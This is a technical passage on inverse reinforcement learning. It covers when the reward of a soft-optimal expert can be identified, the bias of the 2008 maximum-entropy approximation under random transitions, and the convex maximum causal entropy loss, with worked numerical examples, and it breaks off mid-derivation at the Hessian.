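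If the chance of reaching z falls to 0.1, the predicted split under the zero reward is still even. Under the shaped reward, the average penalty for "risky" falls to 0.2 while its bonus stays at 1, so "risky" leads by 0.8 and its predicted share rises to 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69 percent. If the shaping had followed actual transitions, it would have given a bonus of 2 for each arrival in z and none for choosing "risky". The average bonus would then have fallen from 1 to 0.2, and the predicted share would have stayed at 50 percent.

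This kind of error can reverse a decision. Suppose the true reward for "risky" is −0.5 and everything else is zero. Adding the same shaping changes the reward for "risky" to 0.5 and the reward in z to −2. Under either reward, the soft-optimal expert chooses "risky" 38 percent of the time in the original environment. If the chance of z were 0.1, a machine that maximised the shaped reward would choose "risky" every time, because its expected shaped reward would be 0.3. Each choice would lose 0.5 under the true reward.

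Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a rule estimated from people's behaviour can fail when public policy changes, because people then make different plans. Cao and colleagues cite it as the reason for wanting the true reward. For a soft-optimal expert, however, the problem is narrower and appears when a change affects the transitions or the discount factor. If those stay the same, adding a known amount to the reward, such as a tax on one action, causes no error, because the shaped and unshaped rewards still differ by the same shaping term and so predict the same response.

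### Errors on rare actions

The formula contains the logarithm of the policy, which is steep near zero. If the expert takes an action with probability 0.01 and the observer's estimate is 0.001, the recovered reward for that action is too low by β log 10, or about 2.3β. The same absolute error at a probability of 0.5 changes the reward by only about 0.02β.

The problem is worse when the observer has little data. An observer who records 100 visits to a state has a 37 percent chance of never seeing an action that the expert takes with probability 1 percent. If the action is missing from the record, the formula gives it a reward of minus infinity.

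*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) bounds the error in estimating log π. To be 95 percent sure that the error is below 0.1, the bound requires about 890 visits to the state for an action with probability 0.5 and about 2.2 million for one with probability 0.01. The bound is very cautious for rare actions, since a standard normal approximation gives about 380 and 38,000 visits. Even under that approximation, the rare action needs about a hundred times as much data as the more likely one.

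Whether this matters depends on how one measures the error. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) weights squared errors by how often the expert takes each action in each state. An error of 2.3 on an action with probability 0.01 then adds only about 0.05 to the average for that state. The paper's bounds depend on α, the lowest probability that any candidate policy gives to an action, only through log(1/α), which grows slowly as α shrinks. This is reassuring if the goal is to describe the expert in its original environment, but less so for transfer, because an action that was rare there may be the best one in the new environment.

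Random transitions add to the problem because the observer must estimate the probability of each possible result of an action, and a rarely chosen action supplies few examples. If each action had only one possible result, a single observation would show where it leads.

### What extra assumptions recover

Better estimates cannot determine the free function V, so the observer needs more evidence or another assumption. The two-step example is a simple test of these options. Suppose the shaped reward is now the expert's true reward, and the observer sees the even split and wants to predict behaviour when the chance of z is 0.1. The correct answer is 69 percent. The rewards in the table leave out constants that apply to a whole period and do not affect behaviour.

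| What the observer adds | Reward recovered | Predicted share of "risky" |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's policy in a second environment | 1 for "risky", −2 in z | 69% |
| The true reward of one action in each state | 1 for "risky", −2 in z | 69% |
| A reward of 0 for "safe" and for one action in each of y and z | 0 everywhere | 50% |
| A reward that depends only on the state | 0 everywhere | 50% |
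| The smallest average squared reward | 0 everywhere | 50% |
| The fewest reward features | 0 everywhere | 50% |

All six fit the original behaviour perfectly. Each of the four that fail would have given the right answer if the true reward had been zero.

### A second environment or discount factor

Suppose the observer sees the same expert, with the same reward, in two environments. The formula for r must give the same reward in both, so the two policies satisfy

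β log π₁(a | s) − β log π₂(a | s) = V₂(s) − V₁(s) + γ₁ E₁[V₁(s′) | s, a] − γ₂ E₂[V₂(s′) | s, a]

These are mk linear equations in only 2m unknowns, the values of V₁ and V₂. Cao and colleagues prove that they determine the reward up to a constant if the environments are value-distinguishing. This means that a shaping term in one environment can equal a shaping term in the other only if at least one of the two potentials is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same kind of condition from its own results on shaping. With enough equations, the system may have no solution, which means that no single reward explains both policies.

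A different discount factor can be enough. When Cao and colleagues added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 to their random problem, the loss again fell close to zero from all six starting points, and the extra policy resolved the ambiguity in the reward. They also prove that two discount factors always suffice in a class of problems with one continuous state, linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic rewards. (The earlier argument about stationary points does not carry over to the combined loss, but in logarithms the problem is still linear and convex.)

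Kareem Amin, Satinder Singh and co-authors had shown that, for strictly optimal experts, suitably chosen environments determine a state-only reward up to scale and a constant. The soft-optimal model removes the uncertainty about scale if β is known.

If the two environments are too similar, a small error in the log-odds can become a large error in the recovered reward. In the two-step example, let the chance of z be 0.5 in one environment and q in the other. The log-odds of "risky" then differ between the environments by (0.5 − q) times how much more y is worth than z. Seeing 51 choices in 100 instead of 50 shifts the log-odds by about 0.04. An error of that size makes the estimate of how much more y is worth wrong by 0.1 when q is 0.1, and by 4 when q is 0.49. Cao and colleagues note that the result's stability depends mainly on whether the linear system is well conditioned.

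This approach recovers the true reward without restricting its form, but someone must find or create a second environment, and the expert must know about the change and have adapted to it. Researchers can arrange this in a laboratory, but it is usually impossible for an economist studying a country whose taxes have barely changed in decades.

### The same reward in every period

A deadline can provide the same kind of information as a second environment. If the reward is the same in every period and the observer knows the final payoff, any change in behaviour as the end approaches must come from having fewer periods left.

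In the shop, when the shelf is empty, the log-odds of ordering one item over none are 0.200 in the last period and 0.247 in the period before. The immediate costs are the same, so the extra 0.047 comes from the order's effect on the next period. The ordered item is left unsold with probability 0.1, so having it in the next period must be worth about 0.47. Comparisons like this supply the missing values, and the formula then gives the costs up to a constant.

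Kuno Kim and three co-authors published a version of this result for deterministic transitions in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random ones. The result requires that the agent can reach every state after the same number of steps, and that different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. A chess piece that must move one square horizontally or vertically at every step fails the first requirement, because the colour of its square alternates. Adding c to the reward on every black square and subtracting c/γ on every white one doesn't change its behaviour.

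Random transitions make the second requirement harder to meet. It is enough for each state to have at least as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. Even when the theorem applies, an accurate estimate can require a lot of data. Using only the shop's two log-odds, an observer would need more than 300,000 decisions in each period to estimate the value of the leftover item to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence.

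Like a second environment, this recovers the true reward if the expert's reward stays the same throughout. Many policies could not result from any unchanging reward, so the data can sometimes show that this assumption is wrong.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward depends only on the current state, the expert can prefer one action to another only because of where they lead. The log-odds between two actions must therefore equal γ/β times the difference in the expected value of the next state. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward exists exactly when some value function V satisfies all these equations. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when adding a constant to V is the only change that preserves all these differences.

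With deterministic transitions, or with enough independent actions in each state, uniqueness depends on whether all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The chessboard fails again, because all moves from a given square lead to squares of the same colour, so no black square is linked to a white one. With random transitions and few actions, linking all the states does not guarantee uniqueness. If there is only one action, for example, the policy contains no information about the reward, even if that action can lead to many different states.

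The state-only assumption rules out penalties for effort, fuel use or anything else that depends on the action. It can be tested in principle by checking whether the state-only equations have a solution, but passing this test is weak evidence. In the table's example, the true reward is higher for choosing "risky", yet the equations still have a solution, a reward of zero everywhere. Adversarial IRL, a method that fits rewards with neural networks, relies on this assumption when it aims for a reward that transfers to other environments. That reward is correct if the expert cares only about states. Otherwise, it is one of many rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour.

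### An anchor action with a known reward

Econometricians usually fix the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that this determines everything else, and Kang gives a short version of the proof. Suppose the anchor's reward is zero. Applying the formula for r to the anchor gives

V(s) = −β log π(anchor | s) + γ E[V(s′) | s, anchor]

This is the ordinary value equation for an agent that always takes the anchor and receives −β log π(anchor | s) each time. It is linear in V and has a single solution when γ is below 1. Putting that V back into the formula gives the reward of every other action, with no search needed. Random transitions only change the coefficients of the linear system.

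Whatever numbers the researcher assigns to the anchor, some reward with those values is compatible with the policy. Kang therefore calls the assumption a normalisation that fixes the location of the reward without restricting which preferences the model can represent. This is right about fit, but the location is a separate number in each state, and those numbers affect predictions once the transitions change. In the table, setting the anchors to their true rewards gives the correct prediction, while setting them to zero for convenience does not.

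An anchor is most convincing when the researcher can measure its reward independently. In a model of bus maintenance, the anchor could be replacing the engine, if the researcher knows what a new engine costs. The anchor's probability must also be easy to estimate, so a rare action is a poor choice. An error in the anchor's log-probability can cause an error in V up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large, which is 20 times at γ = 0.95.

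### Least squares

Belomestny and colleagues choose the compatible reward with the smallest average square, weighted by how often the expert takes each action in each state. They estimate the policy from the recorded behaviour, then solve for V. The objective is quadratic and strictly convex in V, so it has one minimum whether or not the transitions are random. Gradient descent with small steps will find it, but may be slow because at γ = 0.95 the curvature can differ between directions by a factor of up to about 1,500.

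Random transitions complicate the calculation when their probabilities are unknown. The objective involves the square of an expected next value, and squaring a single observed value gives a biased estimate of that square. Belomestny and colleagues handle this with an algorithm that updates two sets of estimates at different speeds, and they bound its error.

Their main guarantee is that the squared error of the exact least-squares reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N observations, up to logarithmic factors, if the candidate policies include the expert's. This error is measured against the least-squares reward for the expert's true policy, which need not be the true reward. They say that their method selects a representative of the compatible rewards and does not remove the ambiguity. A representative is useful for comparing two studies of the same environment, since both would be estimating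 the same reward, but it gives no reason to trust predictions for a different environment.

### Sparsity and rank

Shehab and colleagues consider rewards that may change every period, which adds a free function V for each period. They propose two ways to choose among the compatible rewards.

One option is to pick the reward that changes least often. This problem has an exact and efficient solution here, although minimising a number of changes is usually a hard, non-convex problem. Working backwards from the end, the algorithm finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain, checking each candidate by solving linear equations. It then starts a new stretch before it.

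They tested the algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid with wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. The reward changed five times over 50 steps. The algorithm found all five changes when given either the exact policy or 8 million trajectories, but it found an average of 3.5 with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. With less data, the expert's preferences therefore look steadier than they are. The algorithm is proven to find the fewest changes consistent with the policy, but the true reward may have more.

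The other is to explain the rewards in all periods with as few features as possible. The matrix of these rewards, with one column per period, then has low rank. Minimising the rank is again hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is convex. The matrix with the smallest nuclear norm does not necessarily have the lowest rank.

They then tested the learned rewards on two altered grids, one with barriers and one with sticky squares, and scored how well the resulting policies predicted the actions of an expert with the true reward. The scores are log-likelihoods, so higher is better.

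| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copied from the original grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Optimal for a reward whose weights drift randomly over time | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Optimal for a single unchanging reward (maximum-entropy model) | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward did nearly as well as the true one. The unchanging reward did worse than copying the old policy in both grids, and the drifting reward did worse in the grid with barriers, so learning a reward does not guarantee better transfer than imitation. The comparison favours the low-rank method, though, because Shehab and colleagues built the true reward from two features, one for a home square and one for a water square. A method that prefers few features recovers such a reward well. If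 an expert's real motives were more complicated, the method would return the simplest reward that fits.

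## The 2008 maximum entropy model and its approximation for random transitions

The methods in the previous section start from the expert's policy. Someone studying a city's taxi drivers doesn't have that policy, because most junctions appear in only a few of the recorded trips. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) instead fits a reward to whole recorded trips, and many later methods build on its model. The model's loss is convex when each action has one possible result. For random transitions, the paper uses an approximation that keeps the loss convex but treats the agent as having some control over which random outcomes occur.

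### A probability for every path

The reward of a path ζ is a weighted sum θᵀf(ζ), where θ is the list of reward weights and f(ζ) is the path's feature counts, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Abbeel and Ng had shown that matching the expert's expected feature counts is enough to earn the same average reward as the expert, but many mixtures of behaviour match the same counts.

Ziebart and colleagues chose among them with the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Of all the probability distributions that satisfy the known constraints, it selects the one with the highest entropy, since any other would favour some paths for no reason found in the data. With deterministic dynamics, the result is

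P(ζ) = exp( θᵀf(ζ) ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θᵀf) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e.

Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. Some earlier models based an action's probability on the best path that follows it, which gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. A soft-optimal driver with β = 1 behaves as the path model predicts. The shared road's soft value is higher by log 2 because it leads to two routes, so the driver takes it with probability two thirds.

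Gleave and Toyer (2022) prove in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two models agree when the dynamics are deterministic. The probability that a soft-optimal agent follows a path is the product of exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)) over the path's steps. With only one possible next state s′ and no discounting, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′). Each V(s′) then cancels with the −V(s′) in the next step, which leaves exp(total reward − V(start)). Z is therefore the exponential of the soft value at the start.

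### Fitting the weights

The loss for a recorded path is its negative log-probability:

L(θ) = log Z(θ) − θᵀf(ζ)

The second term is linear in θ. The first is a log-sum-exp of linear functions, which is convex, so the loss is convex too. Its gradient is the difference between two sets of feature counts:

∇L(θ) = (expected counts under the model) − (average recorded counts)

If drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, gradient descent raises the motorway weight. It stops when the predicted and observed counts match, and convexity guarantees that no other weights fit better.

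The problem can still be ill-posed. The curvature of the loss in any direction is the variance of the corresponding combination of features across paths, so the loss is flat along any combination that has the same total on every path. For example, if a feature counts metres climbed minus metres descended, every route between the same two places has the same total, so no number of trips can determine the feature's weight. This is potential shaping, with height as the potential. A best fit may also not exist, as with the shopkeeper who always orders one item. If no recorded driver makes a hard left turn, the fit keeps improving as the weight for such turns falls towards minus infinity. Ziebart and colleagues trained their model with a form of gradient descent that acts like an L1 penalty, which helps to keep such weights finite.

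### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, collected over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They represented the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each way of continuing at a junction. Twenty-two features described the type, speed and width of the roads on a route and the turns between them. After discarding about 30 percent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on 7,403 trips.

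Each method predicted the route from its start and destination. The table gives the average share of the route's distance that the prediction matched, and the share of trips in which it matched at least 90 percent.

| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
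| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The improvements over the other methods were statistically significant, although the margin over the action-based models was small. Ziebart and colleagues believed their study was the largest application of IRL at the time.

The taxi study could not test how the model handles random transitions, because a driver who turns onto a road always ends up on that road. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues explain in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that many random factors affect how long a driver spends on a road segment, but that they included only the expected duration, as part of the segment's cost. When every transition probability is 1, the formulas for random transitions reduce to the deterministic one, so errors in how those formulas handle chance could not have affected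 the taxi results.

### From an exact mixture to an approximation

To extend the model to random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues imagine that chance settles everything in advance. An outcome sample o lists the next state that every action would lead to. Once o is fixed, the process is deterministic and the original path model applies, with its own normalising sum Z(θ, o). Averaging over the samples gives what this section calls the exact mixture:

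P(ζ) = Σₒ P(o) exp( θᵀf(ζ) ) / Z(θ, o), summing over the samples o under which the path ζ is possible

The number of outcome samples grows so fast that this sum is generally impossible to compute. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assume that random transitions have only a limited effect on behaviour and that Z(θ, o) is the same for every o. It then comes out of the sum, and what remains is the total probability of the samples that allow the path, which is the product of the transition probabilities along it:

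P(ζ) ≈ exp( θᵀf(ζ) ) × Π P(s′ | s, a) / Z(θ)

A program can calculate this backwards from the end, like the soft value. The only difference is that the approximation handles chance by adding log Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)) to an action's reward, where the soft-optimal agent adds the average of V(s′).

The approximation also keeps the loss convex. The transition probabilities do not depend on θ, and they only add a constant to the logarithm of each path's weight. The new Z(θ) is still a sum of exponentials of linear functions, so its logarithm is convex. The model is an exponential family, and the gradient of the loss is again a difference in feature counts.

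The exact mixture lacks this structure. Its log-probability is

log Σₒ exp( log P(o) + θᵀf(ζ) − log Z(θ, o) )

Each term inside the exponential is a linear function minus a convex one, so it is concave. A log-sum-exp is convex when its terms are linear, but it can be neither convex nor concave when they are concave. For the loss to be convex, this log-probability would have to be concave. Ziebart and colleagues' assumption that Z(θ, o) is constant therefore made both the model computable and its loss convex.

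### A lottery

A constructed example shows the problem with this assumption. An agent with β = 1 chooses once between two options. "Safe" gives a reward of 1, and "risky" gives 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. A soft-optimal agent compares the average rewards, 1 and 0.5, and chooses "risky" with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5)), or about 38 percent.

The approximation gives the safe path a weight of exp(1), or 2.72, winning a weight of 0.1 × exp(5), or 14.84, and losing a weight of 0.9. The two risky paths account for 15.74 of the total weight of 18.46, so the model predicts that the agent takes the risk 85 percent of the time. It also gives winning a probability of 80 percent overall, although no policy can win more than 10 percent of the time.

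Z is far from constant here, since it is 151.1 if the ticket would win and 3.7 if it would lose. The exact mixture does not assume a constant Z and predicts 34 percent, which is close to the right answer, but for the wrong reason. It describes an agent that knows the result beforehand and takes the risk 98 percent of the time when the ticket would win and 27 percent of the time when it would lose.

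The lottery also confirms that the exact mixture's loss is not convex. Suppose the record contains one safe choice. As the prize goes from minus infinity to infinity, the loss rises from 0.28 to 0.42 and levels off at both ends. A convex function with an upper bound on the whole line must be constant, so this loss is not convex. Although it is quasi-convex, gradient descent hardly moves if it starts at a prize of 10, because the slope there is about 0.00002.

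### Why the approximation favours risk

Two years later, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) described this fault themselves in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Under the approximation, the agent in effect chooses the next state and incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that state's probability. In the lottery, the penalty for choosing to win is log 10, or about 2.3, so the prize of 5 is worth about 2.7, well above the safe payment of 1.

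The approximation never undervalues a gamble, because the logarithm of an average exponential is never smaller than the plain average. In the lottery, it values the risky option at 2.76 instead of 0.5. Bad outcomes also have very little effect on this value, because their exponentials are close to zero. If losing gave a reward of −100 instead of 0, the predicted share of risky choices would fall only from 85.3 to 84.5 percent, while a soft-optimal agent would practically never take the risk. Gleave and Toyer give a similar example, in which a shortcut leads to the goal half the time and to a reward of −100 otherwise. If the agent discounts the future heavily enough, the approximation favours the shortcut.

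When the stakes are small compared with β, the bias is small. For a prize of 0.5, both the approximation and the soft-optimal model predict the risky choice 28 percent of the time. The original assumption that randomness has little effect on behaviour is reasonable in such cases, but becomes less so as β shrinks.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also found that the bias hurts prediction. They simulated three agents chasing and avoiding each other on a 4 by 4 grid, where each agent's attempts to move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1. Across six settings, a causal entropy model, which averages over chance, consistently predicted the agents' next actions better than a model with the log-probability penalty. The test was small, with five training runs of 40 steps per setting.

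### What the fitted reward looks like

When we fit a reward, the expert's choices are given, so the bias appears in the reward instead. Suppose the agent in the lottery is soft-optimal, and an observer who knows the payments for playing safe and for losing wants to estimate the prize from unlimited data.

If the observer chooses the prize so that the approximation predicts the risky option 38 percent of the time, the estimated prize is about 2.0. The approximation exaggerates the gamble's appeal, so a smaller prize is enough to explain the agent's choices. If the observer minimises the loss exactly, which by the gradient formula means matching the number of wins, the estimate is only about 0.35. The agent wins in 3.8 percent of rounds, and under the approximation even a modest prize would make wins more common than that.

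| Method | Prize | Predicted risky share | Predicted share if the chance of winning were 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 5 | 38% | 82% |
| Approximation, matching choices | 2.0 | 38% | 61% |
| Approximation, minimising the loss | 0.35 | 28% | 31% |

The loss is convex, so gradient descent with small steps will approach 0.35 from any starting point. This value is wrong, and more data makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

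If the observer has to fit all three rewards, the minimum gives winning and losing the same reward and the safe option a reward 0.5 higher. The agent wins exactly as often as chance allows, and under the approximation, an agent that does so is indifferent between winning and losing. The soft-optimal model would determine only that the safe reward is 0.5 above the average risky one, and would leave the difference between winning and losing open. The approximation sets this difference to zero, which is wrong for this agent.

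With a finite record, the estimate also depends on luck. Suppose the agent takes the risk in 38 of 100 rounds and the observer again fits only the prize. The estimate is 0.84 if the agent wins six times and −0.30 if it wins twice, as if winning were a punishment. If it never wins, the estimate is minus infinity. The estimates differ even though the agent takes the risk equally often in all three cases.

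In a footnote to the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues recognise the variance that random transitions add to the recorded feature counts, and say that removing it would make better use of finite data. This leads them to mention an "incomplete (and non-convex) log-likelihood". In statistics, "incomplete" means that the data lack some of the relevant variables. Their remedy is an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which fits the model to initial feature counts and then runs the resulting policy in the environment to get better ones. They had no space to set out the likelihood, and they do not say whether it is that of the exact mixture. The footnote therefore warns of non-convexity without showing where it comes from. (For a soft-optimal expert, two steps are enough to make the likelihood loss fail even quasi-convexity.)

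### A better derivation of the same model

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the approximation as a model in its own right. They start from q(ζ), the product of the starting probability and the transition probabilities along a path. Among all path distributions p that match the expert's feature counts, they look for the one closest to q, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

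KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(ζ) ( log p(ζ) − log q(ζ) )

Setting the derivative to zero under the constraints gives log p(ζ) = log q(ζ) + θᵀf(ζ) + constant. This is exactly the 2008 approximation, with the reward weights as the multipliers that enforce the constraints. The derivation needs neither outcome samples nor a constant Z. (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had proposed a similar starting point in 2009, when they called their earlier treatment approximate.)

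Snoswell and colleagues also say that the solution gives unique reward weights. The path distribution is unique, but different weights can produce it if some combination of features has the same total on every path, as with the net climb on a taxi route.

Snoswell and colleagues also found an error in the published algorithm. It calculates action probabilities from the approximation but then predicts feature counts by running those actions through the real transitions. Its counts therefore differ from the path model's, and its steps do not follow the gradient of the convex loss. They proved this using an environment where every action leads to every state with equal probability. The algorithm predicts equal visits to all states whatever the reward, while the path model predicts more visits to states with high rewards. They replaced the algorithm with one that computes the correct gradient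 in time proportional to the length of the longest path.

This correction makes the algorithm consistent with the model, but the model still doesn't match the agent. In that environment, no real agent could visit some states more than others after the start, so the old algorithm's visit counts were right for a real agent. In the lottery, the old algorithm (in its revised 2010 form) would settle on a prize of 2.0, because running the actions through the real transitions amounts to matching the agent's choices. The corrected gradient leads to 0.35, which is further from the true value of 5.

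In their experiments, however, the correction helped. They used 50 demonstrations from an optimal policy in FrozenLake, a 4 by 4 gride where the agent slips at random. They measured how much value an agent loses, summed over all states, by acting optimally for the learned reward instead of the true one. The average loss was 55.2 with the exact algorithm, 634.0 with the 2008 version and 596.7 with the 2010 revision. The demonstrations were also more likely under the exact algorithm's rewards, which is expected because it maximises this likelihood correctly.

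More data did not reduce the exact algorithm's error to zero. Snoswell and colleagues traced this to the demonstrations, since even an optimal policy reaches the goal in only about 82 percent of episodes. When they kept only the successful episodes, the error fell to zero, as the lottery example would suggest. Without the failures, the demonstrations resemble those of an agent that can choose not to slip, which is the kind of agent the model describes. For real data, though, discarding unlucky episodes requires knowing the expert's goal in advance, which is part of what IRL is meant to discover. Their largest test, on 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, again used deterministic transitions.

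The new derivation also makes it clear where the bias comes from. The divergence from q splits into two parts:

KL(p ‖ q) = −(entropy of the actions) + (average divergence of p's transitions from the real ones)

The second part penalizes changes to the transition probabilities but does not forbid them. When the prize is 5, the model raises the chance of winning after a risky choice from 10 to 94 percent. If p had to keep the real transition probabilities, the second part would be zero, leaving only the entropy of the actions, which maximum causal entropy uses.

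## Maximum causal entropy: a convex objective under random transitions

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's 2010 remedy holds the transition probabilities fixed and maximises only the entropy of the agent's choices, called causal entropy. The resulting agent is soft-optimal, and the loss for fitting its reward is convex for any transition probabilities if the reward is linear in its parameters.

### Causal entropy

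The causal entropy of a policy adds up the entropies of its choices along the way:

H(π) = Σₜ E[ −log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Each term depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. As Gleave and Toyer point out, the ordinary conditional entropy of the actions given all the states also depends on states the agent has yet to reach. In the lottery from the previous section, playing safe, winning and losing lead to three different states. The final state therefore determines the choice, so this conditional entropy is zero for every policy.

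The entropy of the whole path has a different fault. For a fixed starting state and no discounting, the chain rule of entropy splits it into two parts:

entropy of the path = H(π) + Σₜ E[ entropy of the next state, given sₜ and aₜ ]

The agent cannot change the transition probabilities, but it can raise the second part by choosing actions with unpredictable results more often. Maximising path entropy therefore favours uncertain outcomes for their own sake. If the lottery paid nothing, an agent that maximised causal entropy would choose "safe" and "risky" equally often, while one that maximised path entropy would choose "risky" 58 percent of the time, even with the chance of winning fixed at 10 percent. With deterministic transitions, the second part is zero and the two entropies are equal.

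### Matching the expert's features

Maximum causal entropy IRL starts from the expert's average feature totals. Among all policies with the same feature expectations, it selects the one with the highest causal entropy:

maximise H(π) subject to E[ Σₜ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = φ̂

Here φ lists the features of a state-action pair, and φ̂ is their total over a demonstration, averaged across the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer mention a justification from game theory for maximizing entropy. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum-entropy choice has the smallest expected log loss.

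In the example used for the rest of this section, an agent can "stay", which ends the process, or "go", which takes it to a junction half the time and otherwise ends the process. At the junction, it turns left or right. The only feature counts left turns, and the expert turns left in 12.5 percent of runs.

If a policy goes with probability p and then turns left with probability q, matching the expert requires pq/2 = 0.125. The policies p = 1, q = 0.25 and p = 0.25, q = 1 both satisfy this, but their average, p = q = 0.625, turns left in 19.5 percent of runs instead of the required 12.5 percent. The set of matching policies is therefore not convex, and Gleave and Toyer note that the problem is not convex in general. This is because the probability of a later action includes the probabilities of the earlier choices that lead to it, so the constraint contains products.

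These products disappear if we describe behaviour by visit frequencies. Let μₜ(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at time t and takes action a. The frequencies must be non-negative, agree with the starting state and satisfy

Σₐ μₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) μₜ(s, a)

These conditions are linear in μ, and the transition probabilities appear only as coefficients. Any frequencies that satisfy them come from some policy, which we recover by dividing μₜ(s, a) by its sum over the actions in state s. The feature expectations are also linear in μ. Causal entropy becomes the sum of −μₜ(s, a) log( μₜ(s, a) / Σₐ′ μₜ(s, a′) ), which is concave because −x log(x/y) is jointly concave in x and y, so the problem is convex in μ. In the example, the solution is to go with probability 4/7 (about 0.57) and to turn left at the junction with probability 7/16 (about 0.44).

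### The min-max loss

To solve the problem, attach a weight to each feature's mismatch and add the result to the objective:

H(π) + θᵀ( E[ Σₜ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − φ̂ )

For fixed θ, the term θᵀφ̂ is a constant. Maximising the rest over policies is the planning problem of a soft-optimal agent with β = 1 and reward θᵀφ, so the weights on the constraints are reward weights. The dual problem is to find the θ that makes this maximum as low as possible. For a general reward r and any β, the function to minimise is the min-max loss:

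L(r) = J*(r) − (average return of the demonstrations under r)

J*(r) = max over π of [ expected return of π under r + β H(π) ]

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this loss is convex. For any fixed policy, the expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by visit frequencies, and the entropy does not depend on r, so the expression in brackets is affine in r (a linear function plus a constant). J* is convex because it is the maximum of these affine functions over all policies. Subtracting the demonstrations' return, which is linear in r, keeps the loss convex. The functions stay affine whatever the transition probabilities are, so the loss is also convex under random transitions.

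In the example, with β = 1, the loss is

L(θ) = log( 1 + √(1 + exp(θ)) ) − 0.125 θ

The square root comes from the one-half chance of reaching the junction. The loss is lowest at θ = log(7/9), about −0.25, where the soft-optimal policy has the same probabilities, 4/7 and 7/16, as the maximum-entropy solution. The lowest loss equals the highest causal entropy, 0.879. This equality holds in general when some policy matches the recorded features, because the problem is convex in the visit frequencies.

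With random transitions, chance can produce recorded averages that no policy can match. If the expert turned left in two of only three recorded runs, no policy can match that share, because the probability of reaching the junction is at most one half. The loss then decreases without limit as θ grows, so no θ minimizes it. With deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, some policy always matches the recorded averages, and the loss cannot go below zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the weights, which guarantees a minimum in either case.

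### One step of gradient descent

For linear rewards, the gradient is again a difference in features:

∇L(θ) = (feature expectations of the soft-optimal policy for θ) − φ̂

Changing θ also changes the soft-optimal policy, but this adds nothing to the gradient because the policy already maximises the objective, so small changes to it have no first-order effect.

Gleave and Toyer set out the resulting algorithm. Each iteration computes the soft values backwards from the last period, which gives the policy for the current weights. The algorithm then works forwards through the transition probabilities to find the policy's visit frequencies, and from these its feature expectations, before updating the weights with a gradient step.

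Gradient descent in the example starts at θ = 0, where the junction has a soft value of log 2, so "go" is worth half that, or 0.35. The policy chooses "go" 59 percent of the time and turns left at half of the junctions it reaches, so it turns left in 14.6 percent of runs. The expert turns left in 12.5 percent, and the gradient is the difference, 0.021. With a step size of 10, θ moves to −0.21, then to −0.245 and −0.250.

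Most of the computation in each step goes into the planning problem, since the backward pass covers every state, action and possible next state in every period. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a way to avoid solving this problem fully each time. Over K rounds, one procedure adjusts the reward while another improves the policy. The regret of each procedure is how much worse it does in total than the best fixed choice in hindsight. The loss at the average of the K rewards exceeds the minimum by at most the sum of the two regrets divided by K. If both regrets grow in proportion to √K, as existing methods achieve in some classes of problems, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

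### Curvature and flat directions

The second derivatives of the loss show which parts of the reward the expert's behaviour can reveal. Treat each feature as if it were a reward, without an entropy bonus. Its advantage Aₜ(s, a) is how much more of the feature the agent expects to collect by taking action a now than by following its policy. With these advantages in a vector, the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, is

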